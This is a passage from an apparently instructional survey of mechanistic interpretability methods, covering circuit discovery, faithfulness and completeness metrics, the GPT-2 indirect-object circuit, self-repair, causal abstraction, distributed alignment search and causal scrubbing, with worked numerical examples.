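2. Replace the activation on one edge with its value from the partner prompt, and measure how much the metric changes.
3. If the change is below a threshold, delete the edge. Otherwise keep it and go on to the edges that feed into it.

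ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and keeps the other, which has become necessary.

ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges together. It needs one run on each prompt in the pair, plus one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. If edge $e$ carries $h_e$, its estimated effect on the metric $m$ is

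$$s_e \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_e} \cdot \left(h_e^{\text{original}} - h_e^{\text{partner}}\right).$$

This assumes the metric changes in a straight line between the two values. Suppose the metric is $\min(h_e, 1)$, and the edge carries 2 on the original prompt and 0 on its partner. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the metric is flat around 2, so its gradient there is 0 and EAP's estimate is $0 \times 2 = 0$. A variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. In this example the gradient is 1 over half the range and 0 over the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is correct. Both versions score edges one at a time and can miss effects that appear only when several edges change together.

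Other methods, such as Edge Pruning, use gradient descent to learn which edges to leave out of the circuit. They usually find smaller circuits, but the result also depends on training settings such as the learning rate.

With EAP-type methods, the researcher has to decide how many of the top-scoring edges to keep. A common rule is to keep the smallest circuit that reaches a target score. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models process the difference between living and non-living things, sets the target at 85% faithfulness.

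### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness, as researchers now usually compute it for circuits, is the share of the model's performance that survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. If $m(M)$ is the full model's average score, $m(C)$ the circuit's and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

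Suppose that the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit 3.1 and the fully ablated model 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is $2.6/3.0 \approx 0.87$. With another kind of ablation, the fully ablated model scores −0.5 and the same circuit 1.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is $2.0/4.0 = 0.50$. The circuit would therefore meet the 85% target only with the first kind of ablation.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the published circuit for the John and Mary task, which scored 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. Scores can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. One automatically discovered circuit in the same tests scored 1.486.

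A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two identical pathways, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and that either one is enough for the full logit difference of 3.5. A circuit that consists of $P_1$ alone has perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should stay similar when an experimenter removes the same parts from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

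$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is all of $P_1$, nothing remains of the circuit and its score falls to, say, 0.5, while the model still scores 3.5 thanks to $P_2$. The difference of 3.0 exposes the missing pathway.

Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing each part in turn is not a good enough test, because in a circuit with both pathways no single removal would matter. Wang and colleagues instead look for a set $K$ whose removal makes the part $v$ matter, so that

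$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With $P_2$ removed, taking away any essential part of $P_1$ lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish because it involves testing subsets of the circuit, and the number of subsets doubles with every part added. A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, even without counting each head separately at each position. Researchers test a sample of them, or only check how well the model performs without the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits in practice are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

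### The indirect-object circuit

Linguists call Mary the indirect object of "John gave the drink to Mary", so researchers know the task as indirect object identification, or IOI. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Counting each head at each position separately, it uses 1.1% of the possible nodes. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

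| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and copy its position |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | find the same position through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
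| Name mover heads | the final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | the final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | the final "to" | copy the right name, mainly when the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues tested these roles as well as the heads' importance. To see whether the three name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads, one for the name "John" and one for its position, and found that the position signal had the larger effect.

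If the model depends on spotting repeated names, repeating the correct answer should confuse it. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original task. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

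The circuit had a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of its performance. They compared the two scores without subtracting the score of a fully ablated model. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worst on completeness. Its score stayed close to the model's when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found some that made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the circuit's original score.

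The 26 heads also don't include the MLP layers, which stayed intact in all the tests. The model could not do the task with every MLP after the first layer removed. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads move information about names while the network's other components work normally.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues repeated the evaluation with small variations. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Using resampled activations instead of average ones lowered it, and so did ablating every token position. The median score was well over 100% in the version that best matched the published hypothesis, which specifies edges at specific positions. Other versions gave scores below 0%. They describe six choices in designing an evaluation, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six the same way.

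The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is $3.5/4.1 \approx 85\%$, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 500%, is 288%. On the real data, some individual sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, marks a score as invalid when the denominator is too small. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* averages the scores of individual prompt pairs, so its 85% target may be sensitive to this problem.

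The score can also rank competing circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of the same size produced by four search methods. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model on one set of prompts, then measured how often its top answer matched the model's on new prompts. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed with the model less often. They attribute this to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything around a circuit gives its components unusual inputs, so a circuit can score better because it tolerates the replacements well. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the order reversed in 96.

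These rates should be discounted somewhat. Geng and colleagues also ablated the rest of the network when they measured agreement, so agreement isn't independent evidence of the true mechanism. KL divergence and top answers can also disagree simply because a tiny change in probability flips a close decision. In a separate experiment, they altered the published circuits, replacing between one component and 75% of the components, and scored the results with resample ablation. On the John and Mary task, with 100 test prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits agreed with the model on average only 2.75 percentage points less often than the circuits they were preferred to. The choice of ablation had a much larger effect. On a task about completing a range of years, such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19", resample ablation misordered 4.4% of pairs, while zero ablation misordered 53.4%.

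### Errors the circuit does not make

An average score can hide large differences between sentences. Zhang and colleagues separated the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right from the few that it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the published circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the first group, but on only 15.2% of the second. Picking one of the two names at random would have matched the model on about half of the second group. The circuit usually gives the correct answer when the model does not, so it is a better description of how to do the task than of what GPT-2 small does.

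They then looked for the missing computation. Adding 63 combinations of heads and positions to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Randomly chosen additions of the same size did worse, and so did shifting the output towards the repeated name.

On harder tasks, part of the gap arises because models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and any disturbance can then change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice science tests, but it persisted for the John and Mary task in every circuit and ablation they reported. Before using a circuit to explain why a model fails, researchers should therefore check that the circuit fails in the same way.

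### Self-repair

To check for missing heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later called this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect and also found it after ablating whole layers.

Self-repair distorts the results of any method that scores components separately. Suppose the name movers contribute 3 to the logit difference, and the backups contribute nothing while the name movers are intact but 2.8 when the name movers are ablated. Ablating the name movers then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, which makes the main mechanism look almost irrelevant.

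*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) blocks the compensation by holding some later components at the values they had in the original run. In the invented example, holding the backups at zero gives the correct effect of 3 for ablating the name movers. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary score was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. With compensation blocked, the name movers scored higher, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. Nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, so the method averages over many random choices of which ones to hold fixed.

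Ablating a component while preventing its backups from compensating measures what the component contributes when the network runs normally. An ordinary ablation lets the backups compensate, so it measures how well the network performs without the component. Someone who plans to disable a dangerous capability by removing heads needs the ordinary score, because the backups can compensate for that removal too.

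Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a score called kill, which complements faithfulness by removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone:

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

In the model with two identical pathways, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0. A circuit can also have a high kill score because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. The net score therefore caps the kill score at 1 and subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks.

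### Comparison with chance and repeated searches

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
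- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the experimenter has added at random.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The published John and Mary circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for the year-range task. Researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the John and Mary circuit and 50% from the year-range circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

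Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is closer to the null models that interpretability researchers use for probes. The John and Mary circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, so it is far from arbitrary, even though it doesn't meet the ideal.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits doesn't show whether another search would find the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means that each shares about 72% of its edges with the other. They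 tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 89% of edges shared.

Part of the variation comes from the network. Even when measured exactly, each edge's effect varied between prompts by about half its average. EAP's estimates varied by more than their average. The search settings also matter. In one Llama model, changing the ablation and how scores were combined across prompts turned a circuit of 28 edges into one of 10, with only three edges in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%.

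Some of the other circuits in this study were poor. For the John and Mary task, those from the same Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model at least 69% of the time. Different searches are likely to find different bad circuits, so good circuits may vary less than these results suggest.

Two circuits can also differ in their edges without differing in what they compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to continue with D. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens in five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different edges, but each circuit also worked on the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most token groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their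 method, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

This supports Joshi and colleagues' caution that an ablation shows an effect under the chosen conditions but does not identify a unique location for the behaviour. A researcher can repeat the search on resampled prompts, report the edges that most runs find, and test each circuit on the other runs' prompts before calling two circuits different mechanisms.

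### Circuits made of features

A circuit of heads leaves much unexplained, since one head can do several jobs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use SAE features as nodes instead. At each layer, they write the activation as

$$a = \hat a + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat a$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE missed. Each feature is a node, and so is each error $\varepsilon$. Because the sum is exact, inserting the SAEs doesn't change the model's output until someone ablates a node. The search then estimates each node's effect with gradients, as in EAP-IG, and keeps those above a threshold.

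Marks and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". About 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of that of Gemma 2 2B. With neurons as nodes, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison favors the features, because their circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector of numbers that nobody has interpreted, while a neuron is a single number. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped sharply. Removing those from the attention and MLP layers reduced it less.

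Circuits small enough for people to read in full are less faithful. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues chose circuits of 86 and 223 nodes to study sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees" in detail, and each had a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models they found features that detect whether the subject is plural, mark the end of the inserted clause, or promote the matching verb. Together these form a plausible algorithm, but about four fifths of the performance depends on nodes outside the circuits.

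An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. To study that step, researchers can replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how the active features influence one another on a single prompt. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, keep its attention heads, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. Each feature's direct influence on the input of a later feature is then a simple sum. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly shortened, the influence of feature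 $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s\; v_{\text{in},t}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}.$$

Here $z_s$ is the strength of $s$, $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and attention heads carry that vector forward, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the direction that $t$ reads. If $s$ has strength 2 and writes at two layers, where the products of the other three terms are 0.6 and 0.2, its influence on $t$ is $2 \times (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.6$.

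Holding attention fixed simplifies the graph but leaves out why a head attends where it does. In the John and Mary circuit, most of the computation before the last step steers the name movers' attention towards "Mary". An attribution graph would show information about "Mary" reaching the output, but not how the model selected that name.

The transcoder also only approximates the MLPs. Researchers can correct for this on a given prompt by adding the difference between the real and predicted outputs as an error node, as Marks and colleagues do with SAEs. The graph then accounts for the model's actual output, but error nodes have no interpretation, so it's worth reporting how much of the influence passes through them. Researchers can also run the replacement model without corrections, letting its errors build up from layer to layer, and measure how often its predictions match the original model's.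 Even if they match well, the two models may reach the same answer in different ways. To test this, an experimenter has to change the original model's activations along a feature's direction and check whether later activations change as the graph predicts.

### Weight-sparse transformers

All these methods search for small circuits in networks whose training did not encourage them. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Barez and colleagues explain that after each training step, Gao's team kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, less than 1% of the weights remain.

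This limits how many components can take part in a computation. If each neuron takes input from 10 others instead of 1,000, the number of two-step paths leading to it falls from a million to 100. The resulting circuits for particular tasks are much smaller than in ordinary models, and mean ablation confirmed that they were necessary and sufficient.

At a given size, sparser models have simpler circuits but do worse at their tasks. Larger sparse models can match a smaller model's performance with simpler circuits. But training sparse models takes far more computation than ordinary training, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 124 million. A circuit found in a sparse model is direct evidence only about that model. It can suggest what to look for in GPT-2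 small, but testing the suggestion requires ablations in GPT-2 small itself.

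## Testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm

Even a circuit small enough to read shows only which parts of a network produce its output, not what those parts compute. A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or look up the total in a memorised table. All three methods give the same answers, and an ablation that makes the answers wrong is compatible with any of them.

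A network's accuracy also doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm they produced 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate.

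Testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm requires checking the network's intermediate values. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls for explanations detailed enough to run as a program, with stages that can be located in the network's layers.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm and on the network give matching results. For the three-number adder, suppose the hypothesised algorithm is

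$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z.$$

An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of the network's activations, with no overlap between groups, and a function that translates those activations into a value of the variable. Activations outside the groups are not part of the description. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a specific alignment.

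Let $\tau$ translate a complete state of the network into values for all the variables, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. In slightly simplified notation, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, require that

$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and then translates the resulting state $N_i$. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Mathematicians say that intervening and abstracting commute if the order makes no difference.

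Suppose the adder has two hidden units, $h_1 = x + y$ and $h_2 = z$, and outputs their sum. We align $S$ with $h_1$. On the input $(1, 2, 3)$, setting $h_1$ to 9 makes the network output 12, and setting $S$ to 9 makes the algorithm output 12 too.

Geiger and colleagues work through a larger case, in which the input is four shapes and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches. They built a small network by hand, aligned four hidden neurons with each variable, and checked every intervention the alignment covers. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs. Replacing both intermediate values involves the original input and one source input for each value, so these interventions alone give $81^3 = 531{,}441$ cases. Language models have too many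 possible inputs to check every case, so researchers can only test a sample.

### Interchange interventions

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance what activation stands for $S = 9$. Experimenters get round this by taking the activation from an input for which $S$ is 9. This is activation patching with a prediction attached, and Geiger and colleagues call it an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input, $(1, 2, 3)$. Here $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6.
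2. Choose a source input, $(4, 5, 6)$. Run the network on it and save the activations aligned with $S$, which should represent 9.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, $9 + 3 = 12$.

The number 12 is the correct answer to neither input, since the source adds up to 15. Getting it is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, but one pair of inputs can still mislead. Consider a second network with hidden units $x$ and $y + z$, and suppose a researcher wrongly aligns $S$ with the unit for $y + z$. For the base input $(1, 2, 3)$, the results are:

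| Source input | Algorithm's prediction | Network that computes $x + y$ | Network that computes $y + z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| (7, 5, 4) | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The wrong network passes on the first source because that source's first and last numbers both exceed the base's by 3. More pairs expose the mistake. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's:

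$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[N(b_j, S \leftarrow s_j) = A(b_j, S \leftarrow s_j)\right],$$

where $b_j$ is a base input, $s_j$ a source input, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. On these three pairs, the first network scores 100% and the second 33%.

The choice of pairs affects the score. If the base and the source are the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. If $S$ has the same value in the base and the source for half of the pairs, a patch that does nothing will score at least 50% in an accurate network. It's worth reporting the score separately for pairs on which the prediction changes.

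IIA is also weaker than the definition of causal abstraction because it compares only outputs. Suppose someone claims that $h_1$ stands for the pair $(x, y)$ rather than the sum. Every swap gives the output expected under this claim, so its IIA is 100%. But the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ both make $h_1$ equal to 3, so no function can recover the pair from the activation. The claim therefore doesn't meet the definition.

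### Distributed alignment search

A variable may not have neurons of its own. Suppose the adder's hidden units are $S - z$ and $S + z$, and the output is the second unit. The base input gives $(0, 6)$ and the source gives $(3, 15)$, so replacing the base value $S = 3$ with the source value $S = 9$ should change the output from 6 to $9 + 3 = 12$. Patching the first unit leaves the output at 6, and patching the second changes it to 15, so neither unit carries $S$ alone. The direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ does carry $S$ alone. Patching along it adds $(6, 6)$ to the base activation, which becomes $(6, 12)$, and the output is 12.

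Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by training. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable should occupy. DAS starts with $k$ random directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. For each pair of inputs, it patches only the part of the activation that lies in their span,

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + VV^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

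and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent then adjusts $V$, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that the training did not include.

On the shapes task, DAS found the two-variable algorithm in a trained network even though, according to Geiger and colleagues, there was no sign of it in the weights. DAS can also show where a variable first appears. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked in GPT-2 for a variable that records whether the repeated name comes first in sentences like the one about John and Mary. A single direction in the residual stream had an IIA of about 11% before the ninth of the model's 12 layers and about 70% after it. The output of that layer's attention heads alone had an IIA of 48%, so the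 heads write much of the signal. No individual head in the layer scored above 0%, and the two that Wang and colleagues had identified scored below 20% together.

To use DAS, researchers must first propose an algorithm to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss real structure, and nobody has a systematic way to list the candidate algorithms for a complicated task.

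### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They keep the variable fixed, change everything else, and predict that the answer stays the same, instead of changing the variable and predicting a new answer. *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's series of posts on the method, says that hypotheses define which activations "can be resampled without affecting behavior".

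The adder with $h_1 = x + y$ and $h_2 = z$ outputs 6 on the base input $(1, 2, 3)$. If $h_1$ matters only through $S = x + y$, its activation can come from any input with $S = 3$, such as $(0, 3, 8)$. If $h_2$ matters only through $z$, its activation can come from any input with $z = 3$, such as $(7, 5, 3)$. With both replacements, the output should still be 6, and it is. In the network whose units hold $x$ and $y + z$, the same replacements give $0 + 8 = 8$, so the hypothesis fails there. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. In a deeper network the procedure is recursive, so each replacement activation is itself computed from replacements in earlier layers.

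Causal scrubbing is a demanding test because it disturbs every connection in the network at once, including those inside the circuit. If the behaviour survives, that is good evidence that the hypothesis includes everything the behaviour needs. But the method uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. Geiger and colleagues observe that the method never intervenes on the algorithm, so it doesn't test whether raising $S$ to 9 would give 12. A vague hypothesis can also pass easily. Under the hypothesis that $h_1$ carries the whole input, the method can replace $h_1$'s activation only with one from an identical input, which changes nothing.

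### Several algorithms can fit one network

Suppose an adder copies its inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$ to three hidden units and then adds them in one step. DAS will find $S = x + y$ in this network. Patching in $S = 9$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ turns the hidden state $(1, 2, 3)$ into $(4, 5, 3)$, and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. DAS will also find $y + z$ along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ and $x + z$ along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt 2$, each with an IIA of 100%. All three algorithms are correct abstractions of the network, but reporting only the first would wrongly suggest that the network adds $x$ and $y$ before it adds $z$.

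Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem to a much greater extent in tiny trained networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in both of the ways that researchers search larger models.

One study started with circuits, removing every possible set of parts from a network and keeping the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Reading each neuron as a logic gate then gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. A single neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cutoff for counting it as on is between 0 and 1, and AND if the cutoff is between 1 and 2.

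Two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates were tested by looking for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate gates. Both algorithms fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), with a total of 159 different ways of assigning gates to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had only one circuit explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after about four gates.

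That last result gives some reason to hope that language models, which have to do many things with the same weights, allow fewer alternative explanations. XOR has only four clean inputs, so many interpretations will agree on all of them. The circuit search was also lenient because it did not test for completeness. Méloux and colleagues tried a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers, but those layers had only three neurons each. How far the problem extends to large models is unknown, though the researchers argue that anyone who thinks it disappears there should explain why.

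Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify a single algorithm, because many of the candidates are equally simple, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Stricter criteria would rule out some candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out. The three-unit adder would still have three algorithms under this requirement, because the parts each one ignores have no effect on the output. In such cases the accurate result is the full set of algorithms that fit, together with the interventions that failed to distinguish them. Sun and Toneva avoid the ambiguity by asking whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it.

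### Alignment maps that do the computing

DAS looks only for linear subspaces, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Geiger and colleagues consider the linear representation hypothesis too restrictive to build into the theory, and cite small recurrent networks with "onion" representations that no rotation can separate. The obvious remedy is to allow non-linear alignment maps.

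Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values real inputs can produce. The assumptions are that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
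- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

The proof uses the fact that if every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation, calculate $S$, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map returns an activation from which the remaining layers produce 12. The network need not have calculated $S$, because the map does the addition.

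Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. They used reversible neural networks as the maps because an experimenter must turn the edited coordinates back into activations. On a version of the shapes task, the intermediate variables became harder to find in the third layer with ordinary DAS, but not with non-linear maps. On the John and Mary task, they tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. It reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models with random weights, and it could also be aligned with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

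One candidate algorithm for the shapes task copies the first item and does the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every map, which is chance level on a task with two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues think a larger map would have succeeded. More encouragingly, the non-linear map for the John and Mary task failed on test sentences with names that were not in the training sentences. It had learned about particular names. An ordinary held-out set with the same names would not have revealed this, so the test inputs must differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the claim.

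Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, a non-linear map of eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. A linear map's score instead rose roughly as the model learned, as a measurement of the model should. But Sutter and colleagues could not turn this intuition into a formal argument, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks represent variables linearly. If a network represents a variable non-linearly, a linear map will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network uses a different algorithm.

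The same difficulty arose in the debate about probes, and the controls developed there also apply here. A researcher can run the search on a network with random weights as well and report both scores, and can report IIA for maps of increasing complexity. A variable that can be found with a linear map in the trained network, but only with an eight-layer map in the random one, is a much better candidate than one that requires eight layers in both. Nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, so researchers still have to use their judgement.

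### Patching through dormant pathways

Linear maps have a problem of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units and computes

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the number. The first unit also holds the number but has no connection to the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

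Patching $h_3$ from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives the hidden state $(1, 0, 5)$ and the correct output, 5. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, which does not involve $h_3$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ again. This works because the first unit carries information about $x$ and the second affects the output, although neither contributes to the output when the network runs normally. DAS scores a direction by whether patching along it produces the right output, so it doesn't distinguish this direction from $h_3$.

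There are many ways for this to happen in an MLP layer. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons that write to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues check a direction found there by removing the component that doesn't affect later layers and patching along the rest. If the effect disappears, it depended on the removed component.

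They applied the check to the John and Mary task, again for the variable that records the order of the names. Their main score is the share of the original logit difference that the patch removes. A score above 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average.

| Patch in the ninth layer | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
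| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction looks suspicious on both counts. Most of its effect disappears after the correction, and patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, has a slightly negative effect. The residual stream direction holds up well.

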